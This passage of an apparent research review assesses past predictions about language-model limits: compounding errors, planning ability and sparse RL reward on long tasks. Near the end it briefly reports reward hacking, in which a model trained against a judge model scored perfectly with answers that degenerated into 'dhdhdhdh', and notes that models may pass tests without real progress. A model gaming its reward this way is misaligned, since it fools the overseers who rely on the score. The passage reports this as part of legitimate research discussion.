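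But $p$ did not stay constant. Sinha and colleagues first had models answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% per step, falling that far would have taken 69 turns.

The length of a conversation might itself confuse a model, so Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' past answers. When every earlier answer was correct, the largest models remained nearly perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the researchers inserted, the lower accuracy at turn 100 fell. They call this effect self-conditioning. A model trained to predict the most likely next word tends to follow a run of mistakes with more mistakes. Making the model larger did not eliminate the effect. The researchers also saw it in more realistic agent tests, including one in which the agent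 shops on a simulated website.

Each error made these models more likely to make another, which contradicts the independence assumption in LeCun's formula. The formula therefore overestimated their accuracy.

The result was different for versions of Qwen3 that had learned through RL to think before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 remained stable even when every earlier answer in the conversation was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that RL may direct a model towards getting the task right and away from continuing the text in front of it. They also suggest that the scaffold may help by removing the model's reasoning from earlier turns, so that it approaches each new turn afresh. Consistent with this second explanation, deleting the earlier conversation helped models that had no reasoning. Telling a model to check its own answers did not fully solve the problem.

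Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Without it, even very large models could not add up more than about six numbers at 80% accuracy. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If every step carried the same risk of error, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps. Adding numbers is simpler than carrying out a serious project, and a model can in principle split a long sum into parts, which makes the test easier than its length suggests. Still, this result is hard to reconcile with the view that word-by-word generation must soon go wrong.

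### A million steps without an error

In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues took the opposite approach in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training, and relying on the scaffold to prevent errors. Their system, MAKER, solves the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks one at a time between three pegs and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. With $D$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^D - 1$ moves. In earlier tests, leading models could handle five or six disks but failed almost completely with more. MAKER solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake.

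Each call to the model produces a single move. The prompt contains only a strategy for the whole puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. Because the prompt never grows, neither a long history nor the model's own past errors can degrade its output. In preliminary tests, the error rate per move barely changed as Meyerson and colleagues added disks.

Short calls do not solve the problem on their own. At one error in 1,000 moves, roughly the rate the small model achieved, the chance of a million correct moves in a row is effectively zero. MAKER therefore asks for each move several times and accepts an answer once it has $k$ more votes than any other. If the right answer comes up with probability $p$ and there is a single wrong alternative, the vote picks the right one with probability

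$$P(\text{right move}) = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

With $p = 99.9\%$ and $k = 3$, the error rate per move falls from one in a thousand to about one in a billion, and the chance of solving the whole puzzle rises to 99.9%. The required margin, $k$, grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer puzzle would need few extra votes per move.

Voting would be far too expensive without the decomposition. If each call had to produce 10,000 moves, two answers would almost never match, and the expected cost would rise more than ten-thousandfold according to the formula of Meyerson and colleagues.

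Voting also needs errors to be independent, and these were not entirely independent. If they had been, at most one or two moves should have had wrong answers in both of the first two votes. There were far more when software tried to repair badly formatted answers and allowed very long ones. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong around one time in ten, apparently because the model's reasoning had become confused as it went on. MAKER discards answers that are too long or badly formatted and asks again. This hardly changed the average error rate, but it removed many of the repeated errors that voting cannot correct, though one move still took 18 rounds.

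An ordinary computer program of a few lines can solve the Towers of Hanoi, and Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy because they wanted to test execution alone. More importantly, the exact state of the puzzle fits in a short prompt at every step, unlike that of a large software project. Meyerson and colleagues leave open how a system might find a good decomposition for itself. The result does show that a model which writes word by word can be part of a system that makes a million dependent choices correctly, though the system's success is mostly due to the scaffold.

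### A constant rate of failure

Toby Ord's essay *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, from May 2025, applied the idea of compounding errors to METR's tasks. In place of tokens, Ord counted the minutes that a human expert would need. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every such minute, its success rate on a task of length $t$ is

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon. Ord called this the agent's half-life, by analogy with radioactive decay. An agent with an even chance of completing Monday's work then has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Setting $S(t)$ to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

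$$t_{80} = h\,\frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32\,h$$

By the same reasoning, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of the half-life, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

If GPT-5 fails at a constant rate, its first measured half-life of 137 minutes implies an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR measured 25. This gap alone proves little, since the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* gives a 95% confidence interval of 8 to 65 minutes for the measured 80% horizon. But other measurements also fall short of the prediction. A constant rate predicts 80% horizons 3.1 times shorter than 50% horizons, and Kwa and colleagues found them four to six times shorter. For Claude Opus 4.5, a constant rate implies an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but the measured horizon was 27.

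Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve:

$$S(t) = \exp\!\left[-(t/\lambda)^k\right]$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the overall scale and $k$ sets how the failure rate changes as the task goes on. The rate is constant if $k = 1$, falls if $k$ is below 1, and rises if $k$ is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of $k$ were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6. With $k = 0.6$, GPT-5's half-life implies an 80% horizon of about 21 minutes, close to the measured 25. The estimate for people was 0.37, so if a person and an agent had the same half-life, the person would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

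Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. But a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve, as Ord had pointed out in a footnote to the first essay. If half of all tasks are easy, with a failure rate of 0.1 per hour, and half are hard, with a rate of 1 per hour, the agent succeeds on 64% of one-hour tasks and 22% of eight-hour tasks. A constant rate that matched the first figure would give only 3% for the second. The overall curve flattens because nearly all the successes on long tasks are on easy ones, although the agent's failure rate never changes within any task. METR saw GPT-5 consistently pass some tasks near its half-life and consistently fail others, which suggests that the suite is such a mixture.

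In November, Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that this ambiguity arises whenever the slope $\beta$ of METR's fitted curve is 1 or less. Such a curve is compatible both with a failure rate that stays constant during every task and with one that rises. GPT-5's slope on METR's first estimates was about 0.81, so the gap between 25 and 44 minutes does not show that its failure rate falls, or changes at all, during a task.

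Repeated attempts at the same task offer a way around this problem, because the agreement between them shows how much tasks differ. Using METR's data, Zhao found no evidence that failure rates fall as a task goes on. In the original data, the results for all five of the strongest models suggested that the rates rise. The evidence was weaker in the enlarged suite, and when Zhao kept only the tasks in it that people had been timed on, none of the ten strongest models showed a clear rise.

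Even this analysis must assume that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested the assumption by giving Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, chains of simple arithmetic in which each result fed into the next. The model got the first 24 steps right in 87% of attempts when the chain had 24 steps, but in only 72% when the same chain continued to step 48. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, even though doubling the list added only 144 tokens. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop on longer chains. So a step can be harder just because it is part of a longer task, which is a different problem from accumulated errors.

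When Zhao supplied the correct value after step 24 and asked for the remaining steps as a separate task, Qwen3-8B's error rate fell back to its level on short chains. MAKER's decomposition may have worked partly for the same reason. Zhao's tests used small models doing arithmetic, so the effect may be much larger or smaller for a leading agent working on software. The evidence refutes Ord's constant rate as a description of success across METR's whole suite, but it cannot settle whether the rate is constant within a single task.

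### LeCun's later statements and the verdict

LeCun has qualified the argument without withdrawing it. According to a listener's notes on his May 2023 talk, *Summary of Yann LeCun's talk at Northeastern* (2023), a planner or a chain of thought on top of a language model could solve the problem. Sawtell-Rickson recounts that LeCun acknowledged in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman that independence was a strong assumption. Yet PPC Land reported that he showed the same formula at a New York University seminar on 10 September 2025 and commented, "It's not fixable (without a major redesign)."

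The slide does not give a task length at which models should fail. If "not fixable" means only that the error rate will never reach zero, hardly anyone would disagree, and the claim sets no limit on any particular task. But later results have overturned LeCun's conclusion if it is read as a prediction that word-by-word models could not complete long work correctly. On METR's enlarged suite, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 180 in the three years between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6. METR scores only the finished work, so errors that an agent made and then repaired do not count against it. If each model's failure rate were constant throughout a task, the rate of unrepaired errors per minute of human work would have fallen by the same factor. These results do not settle the slide's other claims, such as that language models cannot be made factual.

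LeCun could reply that reasoning models are the major redesign, and the notes from Northeastern give this some support. But reasoning models are still autoregressive, and the posts of March 2023 called for models that were not. LeCun was also still describing the problem as unfixed in September 2025, so it would be odd to count reasoning models as the solution on his behalf.

The evidence partly overturns the predicted mechanism. Errors did compound, and faster than the formula predicts, in models that answered without reasoning and had their own earlier mistakes in context. RL-trained reasoning removed that effect in tests by Sinha and colleagues, and MAKER avoided it with software. Neither remedy helps with mistakes that an agent cannot detect or undo, and LeCun's formula still applies to those.

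## The prediction that language models could not plan

Sinha and colleagues, like the MAKER team, gave their models a plan and tested only whether the models could carry it out. Subbarao Kambhampati argued that a language model cannot work out a plan for itself, however reliably it performs each step.

### Retrieving a plan and making one

To planning researchers, a plan is a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Every action has preconditions, which must be true beforehand, and effects, which change what is true afterwards. The hard part is finding an order in which no action spoils something that a later one needs. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued that language models know a great deal about actions but cannot put them together in this way. A model's wedding plan may look convincing,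 but only because nobody executes it step by step to see whether it works. On this view, models do "approximate retrieval", meaning they produce something close to the plans they saw in training.

Kambhampati and colleagues argued that a model can't be reasoning its way to each token, because it takes the same time to produce every token whether the problem is easy or hard. They also denied that a model could improve its answers by checking its own work, since training on correct text gives it no particular skill at spotting errors. Some test results supported their view. Only about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without errors and reached the goal. On graph colouring, where linked points must get different colours, GPT-4 was no better at checking answers than at finding them. Letting it criticise its own answers made the results worse, because it rejected correct colourings it had already produced.

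In their proposal, LLM-Modulo, the model suggests a plan, outside programs called critics test it, and the errors they find go back to the model until a plan passes. If the critics are sound, every plan that passes is correct, but whether any plan passes depends on what the model suggests.

### Multiplication as a graph

*Faith and Fate* (2023), by Nouha Dziri and colleagues, made the idea of retrieval more precise. It represents a multi-step problem as a computation graph, with a node for every intermediate result and arrows to the results that depend on it. To multiply 36 by 7, for example, one calculates 6 × 7 = 42, writes 2 and carries 4. Then 3 × 7 = 21, and adding the carried 4 gives 25, so the answer is 252. The "full computation" of a node is the node plus everything that feeds into it. For the 25, that includes both small multiplications and the carry.

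Dziri and colleagues used graphs of models' answers to count how often each full computation had appeared in the training data. On multiplication, the computations behind correct answers had appeared significantly more often than those behind wrong ones. They concluded that models may be matching fragments of calculations they have seen, without having learned a general method. That would explain why models have trouble with longer numbers. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers but about 8 billion of five-digit numbers, so training can cover a far smaller share of the five-digit pairs.

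The evidence is a correlation, and Dziri and colleagues worded their conclusion accordingly. The count is also hard to repeat on a leading commercial model, because companies do not publish their training data. Renaming the parts of a problem is a more practical test of retrieval, since it keeps the logic the same but removes the resemblance to familiar text.

### One problem in several wordings

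Kambhampati's group built renaming into a benchmark, *PlanBench* (2022). Its best-known problems come from Blocksworld, in which a hand moves one block at a time between stacks. In one problem, a blue block sits on an orange block, and red and yellow blocks stand on the table. The goal is to put the orange block on the blue one.

Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle in misleading words. "Object b craves object c" means that b is on top of c, and "harmony" means that the hand is empty. The solution has the same four steps in both versions:

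| Step | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack blue from orange | Feast b from c |
| 2 | Put blue down on the table | Succumb b |
| 3 | Pick up orange | Attack c |
| 4 | Stack orange on blue | Overcome c from b |

The prompt states all the rules in the new vocabulary, so a solver that works from the rules should do equally well on both versions. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) compared models on 600 problems of each kind. It also tested a version that replaces the words with random strings of letters and digits. The table gives scores for prompts without a worked example.

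| Solver | Plain words | Mystery words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | 0.2% | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63% | 0.8% | – |
| o1-preview | 98% | 53% | 37% |
| Fast Downward (a conventional planner) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4 solved 210 plain problems and one mystery problem. Even when the prompt explained how to translate the mystery words back into blocks, it solved only 10% of the mystery problems. This is strong evidence that models of that generation relied on retrieval, because they could translate well but still could not use the translation.

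In September 2024, seven months after Kambhampati's paper, Valmeekam and colleagues tested o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model. It solved 224 of the 600 problems that used random strings, on which earlier models had scored zero. But it solved only 24% of a set of plain problems that needed 20 to 40 steps. When the researchers made goals impossible, it recognised this in 27% of cases and produced a full plan anyway in 54%. Running it on a hundred problems cost about $42, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. The planning program Fast Downward solved each problem in about a quarter of a second on a personal computer.

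### Planning a trip

*TravelPlanner* (2024) tests planning in a setting closer to ordinary work than Blocksworld, which is a small world with complete rules. It gives agents 1,225 trip requests and tools for searching nearly four million records. According to *Can We Rely on LLM Agents to Draft Long-Horizon Plans?* (2024), an agent must choose transport, restaurants, attractions and accommodation for each day, and software checks the plan against all the constraints. GPT-4 succeeded on 0.6% of the requests.

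This score can be low even when an agent satisfies most constraints. If an agent satisfied each of ten independent constraints 90% of the time, only about 35% of its plans would satisfy all ten. Agents also failed because they strayed from the task or chose the wrong tools, so the score does not measure planning alone.

Later scores provide little evidence about current models. Valmeekam and colleagues mention a parallel study by Atharva Gundawar in which o1 did not do well on this benchmark. *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (November 2026) uses a May 2024 version of GPT-4o as its baseline, and that model still struggles.

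In a simpler test from Google's Natural Plan benchmark, models must plan a route through several cities, with a set number of days in each and only direct flights. In an updated version of *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report that Gemini 3 Flash solved 98% of these problems without a planner, while GPT-5.4 solved 5%. They found that the answer key counts a travel day as a day in both cities, whereas some GPT models count it only in the city of departure. The gap may therefore reflect this difference in counting more than a difference in planning ability.

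### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that even reasoning models fail completely beyond a certain level of difficulty. They used four puzzles that they could make harder in small steps by adding pieces.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of *N* disks to another peg | $2^N - 1$ |
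| Checker Jumping | Swap *N* red and *N* blue checkers along a row with one gap | $(N+1)^2 - 1$ |
| River Crossing | Ferry *N* actors and their *N* agents across a river; no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange *N* blocks into given stacks | Depends on the arrangement |

The models had to write out every move without tools, and a simulator checked the moves. The main comparisons were between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and between DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. Each model made 25 attempts at each size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

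On the easiest puzzles, the versions without reasoning did as well as the reasoning versions or better. Reasoning helped at medium difficulty, but both kinds of model scored zero on the hardest puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. The models reasoned more as the puzzles got harder, but less near the point of collapse, although they had plenty of tokens left.

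Shojaee and colleagues then put a complete solution method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt. Accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They found the same with Checker Jumping. The models no longer had to find a plan, so this result points to a weakness in execution and makes it difficult to use the same failures as evidence that models cannot plan.

River Crossing is better evidence for that. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but it failed the three-pair River Crossing, which takes 11, usually breaking a rule after about four moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seldom seen them in training. This explanation is close to Kambhampati's account of retrieval.

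### Objections and replies

In a reply titled *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) attributed the collapse mainly to the design of the tests. Lawsen credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing.

One objection was that longer solutions would not fit within the models' output limit. At roughly ten tokens per move, a Tower of Hanoi solution of $N$ disks needs about $10(2^N - 1)$ tokens. A 12-disk solution therefore needs about 40,950 tokens, within the limit of 64,000, but a 13-disk solution needs about 81,910. Some models had stopped early and written that they did not want to make the answer too long. Yet Lawsen conceded that most models' accuracy collapsed before nine disks, well short of the limit, and proposed that they were choosing to stop.

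The reply in the revised Apple paper is convincing on this point. An eight-disk solution takes 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, and the first wrong move typically came at around move 40. Stopping to save space would leave an answer unfinished, but it would not cause a model to put a large disk on a small one. Shojaee and colleagues nevertheless removed puzzles with more than 12 disks.

Random mistakes at a constant rate don't explain the collapse either. If a model made a mistake every 40 moves on average, it would finish the 31-move puzzle only 46% of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always finished it. In at least one comparison, it also went wrong earlier with 12 disks than with 10. As in Zhao's chains of arithmetic, a step seems to become harder when it belongs to a larger task.

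Lawsen's other main objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) states that $N$ pairs can cross in a boat for $k$ people only if $k \ge 4$ or $N \le 2k - 1$. A boat for three can therefore serve at most five pairs, but Shojaee and colleagues originally tested six or more and counted every answer to those puzzles as a failure. They later dropped those cases. The correction doesn't undermine their argument, because models also failed the three-pair puzzle, which is solvable.

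The Blocks World prompt had a subtler fault. It asked for the shortest solution, but the simulator accepted any valid one. A model that followed the instructions was therefore attempting a problem that can be far harder than the one the researchers graded.

Lawsen also asked four models for a short program to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They wrote it with very high accuracy in fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are well known and probably in the training data, and compared the exercise to letting a student use software in an exam on integration by hand. That is a fair defence of a test of unaided reasoning, but writing and running a program is an ordinary way for an agent to work, so the collapse does not show a limit on what an agent can do with such a puzzle.

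Newer models do better without writing a program. La Malfa and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini, a small reasoning model, Tower of Hanoi puzzles of increasing size, and it solved 73% of them on its own.

### New problems without tools

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp ran the most demanding test of unaided planning in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), which they later updated with models from 2026. They generated 360 new problems in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest for planning software. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. They also made a second version of the problems in which random strings replaced all the names.

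| Solver | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (a prize-winning planner) | 234 | 234 |

PlanBench's original Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. The new ones have up to 477 blocks, and some need more than a thousand steps. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), citing an earlier version of the results, notes that models produced valid plans near the top of this range.

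Because the domains are old and public, a model might still recognise a familiar puzzle behind the random names. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning shows that it did so in four of the eight domains. When the names changed, the number of problems it solved fell from 104 to 97 in those four domains and from 141 to 134 in the other four. If recognition explained the success, the loss should have been much larger in the domains the model did not recognise.

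Conventional planners still have some clear advantages. Scorpion Maidu solved 31 of the 45 problems about planetary rovers, while Gemini solved 16. The planners also used a tiny fraction of the computation that the language models did, running on a single processor core for at most 30 minutes per problem. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, but they say conventional planners are still decisively better at finding the shortest one.

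La Malfa and colleagues' updated results on Mystery Blocksworld are less uniform. Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% of the problems alone, but GPT-5.4 solved only 33%. Across four sets of PlanBench problems, GPT-5.4 averaged 28%, while the smaller and older GPT-5-mini averaged 77%. GPT-5.4's result therefore probably reflects a setting, such as how much reasoning it was allowed, more than a lack of ability. Another language model graded the answers, which adds some noise. When it graded GPT-5.4's answers three times, the Mystery Blocksworld score varied by six points.

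### What RL changed and what tools changed

The models in Corrêa and colleagues' test had no outside help, so their gains come from training. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 differ in many ways, but Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's training for reasoning probably explains most of the jump. Apple's comparison is cleaner because each pair shares the same underlying model. The reasoning versions solved puzzles of medium difficulty that the others could not, and their accuracy collapsed at a higher level of difficulty.

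Kambhampati also credits training for the improvement. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) describes RL as LLM-Modulo moved into training, where a verifier marks the model's answers and RL compiles that signal into the model's weights. This account fits the timing of the improvement and explains why it came in areas where programs can check answers.

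However, Kambhampati and colleagues do not accept that the text a model writes before its answer records its reasoning. They trained small models to imitate the steps of a standard search algorithm and found that the models often reached the right answer despite writing invalid steps. This is a good reason not to trust a chain of thought as an explanation, but it does not show whether the final plan is good.

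In La Malfa and colleagues' system, a language model uses a conventional planner as a tool. The model translates the problem into a formal language and may revise its translation, but the planner finds the plan.

| Model and task | Alone | With a planner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Mystery Blocksworld | 33% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Mystery Blocksworld | 97% | 97% |
| GPT-5-mini, Tower of Hanoi | 73% | 91% |
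| GPT-5-mini, robots painting floor tiles | 26% | 69% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) with long corridors | 76% | 68% |

The planner helped most where the model alone was weak. It made results worse on Sokoban, possibly because translating the puzzle correctly was harder for the model than solving it.

Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) found in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* that external verifiers improved o1's scores and also guaranteed the correctness of any plan that passed, which a higher success rate alone does not do. The guarantee covers only the requirements in the formal description given to the verifier. If that description omits a customer's deadline, a plan that misses the deadline can still pass.

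### The verdict on planning

The conclusion that language models cannot plan by themselves was wrong. Kambhampati and colleagues presented it as a limit of word-by-word models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly contradicts it by solving 231 problems with meaningless names. The claim covers o1's successors because they still write one token after another, although Kambhampati's group suggested in 2024 that o1 was a new kind of system. The original paper had also dismissed chains of thought and training on worked steps as ways round its argument about time. Reasoning models get round that argument because they can write more tokens when a problem is harder. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote substantially more on the problems with meaningless names.

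Later results partly overturn the proposed mechanism. Retrieval describes GPT-4 well, since it could solve a puzzle in familiar words but almost never in strange ones. Reasoning models still do worse when the names change, and DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer problems after the change. But these models can produce long, valid plans for new problems, so even if their compiled skill counts as retrieval, that is no longer a reason to expect them to fail. The claim that models cannot usefully check their own plans has also weakened. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) reports gains on both ordinary and Mystery Blocksworld when models criticise their own plans.

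Apple's researchers also suggested, more broadly, that reasoning models face fundamental barriers. This claim cannot be scored because they did not specify how large a puzzle should remain out of reach, and any system with limited output will fail at some number of Tower of Hanoi disks. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy in Blocks World collapsed at 30 blocks. Within a year, other models were solving Blocks World problems with hundreds of blocks, although they did not have to find the shortest plan.

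## The prediction that long tasks give too little training signal

Reasoning models learned to plan from problems whose answers a program could check. On a puzzle, that check comes after thousands of tokens. An agent doing a week's worth of human work may write millions of tokens before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. Between 2020 and 2025, several people argued that one reward at the end of such a long episode gives a model too little training signal for the resources the episode uses.

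### How long a model waits for feedback

The argument predates today's agents. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, usually called Bio Anchors, estimated how much computation it would take to train a model with as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. One of its inputs was the effective horizon length, which Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* defines as roughly the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to a model makes it better or worse.

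In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra explained the idea to Daniel Filan by asking what counts as one data point. A language model in pretraining gets feedback after every word. A model that plays StarCraft gets it after a ten-minute game, and someone working on a hard mathematics problem may spend an hour before checking the answer in the back of the book. For evolution, one data point is an animal's whole life.

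Bio Anchors considered three ranges, measured in "subjective seconds". A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. The training costs assume 2020 algorithms and a network roughly as powerful as the human brain.

| Wait for feedback | Central estimate of training cost (operations) | Weight in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second to 17 minutes | $10^{32}$ | 15% |
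| 17 minutes to 12 days | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
| 12 days to 32 years | $10^{37}$ | 20% |

Cotra gave the remaining weight to other ways of estimating the training compute. Moving from the shortest range to the longest multiplies the compute by 100,000, so the estimate depends heavily on whether a model must learn long tasks by doing them from start to finish. Cotra pointed out that developers can average out noisy feedback by running many attempts in parallel, but that this doesn't shorten the wait for feedback. To shorten it, they have to reward intermediate steps, such as reaching the kitchen on the way to making coffee.

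Five years later, companies were training language models this way, and Andrej Karpathy made the complaint more concrete. In an interview with Patel on 17 October 2025, he described a model that tries a mathematics problem a hundred times and gets it right three times. RL then makes every token in those three attempts more likely, including the wrong turns the model took before it found the answer. Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw". He also said that RL was terrible but everything before it was much worse.

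Karpathy complains that the reward contains little information and that RL spreads it over the whole attempt, regardless of which steps led to it. The second issue is known as the credit assignment problem.

### The arithmetic

If an agent passes a task with probability $p$, then finding out whether it passed provides, on average, at most

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. The maximum is 1 bit, at $p = 0.5$, when the result is as uncertain as a coin toss. At $p = 0.01$ it is only about 0.08 bits, because a failure is no surprise.

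Pretraining gives the model more information than RL, because it shows the model the right answer every time. Patel's *Bits per sample* (Dwarkesh Podcast, November 2025) uses the example of completing "The sky is". If the model gives "blue" a probability $p$ of one in 100,000, seeing the correct word provides $-\log_2 p$, or 16.6 bits. In RL, the model would guess a word such as "halcyon", learn only that it was wrong, and guess again. Each guess would provide about 0.0002 bits on average.

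Most words are easier than that for a pretrained model to predict. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord estimated that a token still yields about 3 bits late in pretraining. He compared this with GPT-4, which he estimated had about $3 \times 10^{13}$ bits of weights and learned from about $10^{13}$ tokens, or 3 bits of weights per token.

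Ord guessed that o3 wrote about a million tokens on a task at its 50% time horizon, which was then about an hour and a half. The table shows how many RL attempts of a million tokens each a model would need to get as much information as pretraining offers in a million tokens of text.

| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 3 million |
| 10% | 0.47 | 6.4 million |
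| 1% | 0.08 | 37 million |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 263 million |

Even in the best case, the agent would have to write 3 trillion tokens, almost a third of the length of GPT-4's training text. Patel added that models make much of their improvement in the lower rows, where success rates are low. If each tenfold rise in the success rate takes about the same amount of computation, a model going from one success in 100,000 attempts to near-certain success uses four-fifths of the computation before it reaches 10%.

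Longer tasks make the ratio worse. Suppose the number of tokens in an episode grows in step with the time horizon, by a factor of ten a year, while the computation available for training grows by a factor of four. A company that always trained its agents on the longest tasks they could handle could run only 40% as many episodes each year as the year before.

These figures are ceilings on how much a model could learn. Ord warned against reading too much into them, because whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always worth knowing, while many of the bits in pretraining encode details such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. Patel similarly conceded that internet text rarely includes the thinking that led someone to notice and correct a mistake, which is what an agent needs to learn.

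### Comparing attempts

The usual way to reduce the noise is to have the model attempt each task several times. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$ in a group of $G$ attempts, its advantage is its reward minus the group's average:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

Training makes every token in an attempt more or less likely in proportion to the attempt's advantage. In Karpathy's example, the advantage is +0.97 for each of the three successes and −0.03 for each of the 97 failures.

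This lets the wrong turns in successful attempts cancel out, even though it doesn't identify them. Suppose half of 100 attempts succeed, and a useless detour appears in 20 of the successes and 30 of the failures. The successes push the detour up by 20 × 0.5 = 10, and the failures push it down by 30 × 0.5 = 15, so on balance training discourages it. Karpathy was right that the signal from a single attempt is mostly noise, but the average over many attempts points in the right direction. As episodes get longer, each step has less influence on the result, so it takes more attempts to detect its effect.

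Those attempts are the main use of computing time. R1-Zero, a sister model of DeepSeek-R1, made 16 attempts at each question during training. If each attempt were a million tokens long, one task would use 16 million tokens. The model also has to write those tokens one after another, which takes more computing time than reading existing text. If all the attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. At a 1% success rate, all 16 attempts fail 85% of the time.

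### Partial credit

Rewarding partial success makes failed attempts more useful for training. If a programming task has 20 tests, for example, the reward can be the fraction that pass. The 21 possible scores carry at most 4.4 bits, which is still tiny when spread over a million tokens. The larger benefit is that failed attempts can receive different scores, so the model can learn which ones came closer even when no attempt in the group fully succeeds.

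But someone has to write tests that measure progress, and a model may find ways to pass them without making progress. Outside software, there is often no equivalent of passed tests to count. When Patel asked why developers did not simply reward each step, Karpathy replied that there is no obvious automatic way to decide how much credit a half-finished solution deserves.

Many laboratories use another language model to judge a model's work. Karpathy described a training run in which the reward suddenly became perfect because the judge was giving full marks to answers that began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh". The judge's training had included nothing like them. Developers can train the judge to reject that string, but the new judge will have other weaknesses. Karpathy thought a model could safely train against such a judge for 10 or 20 steps, but not for 100 or 1,000.

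An alternative is a value function, which estimates partway through an episode how it will end. It could allow hopeless attempts to be stopped early. According to Patel, DeepSeek's report on R1 helps explain why developers have struggled to build useful substitutes for the final reward.

### Choosing tasks of the right difficulty

A result is most informative when success and failure are equally likely, so developers can start with easy tasks and move to harder ones as the model improves. Patel thinks this is why the order of tasks often matters a lot in RL but little in pretraining. It also explains why programs learned board games so well by playing against themselves, because an opponent of nearly equal strength keeps the chance of winning near 50%.

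For agents, episode length can serve as the measure of difficulty. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) describes a training method that lets an agent take more turns as it becomes more competent, instead of allowing the maximum from the start. The agent receives a single reward of 0 or 1 at the end, so Karpathy's complaint should apply most strongly here.

The method needs tasks at every level of difficulty, and developers have to use some attempts to find out how hard each task is. Tasks also become less useful as the model improves, because an attempt at a task it passes 99% of the time is as uninformative as an attempt at one it passes 1% of the time. Ord noted that this is a problem for anyone who wants to make a fairly reliable model almost perfectly reliable.

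### Why a few bits can be enough

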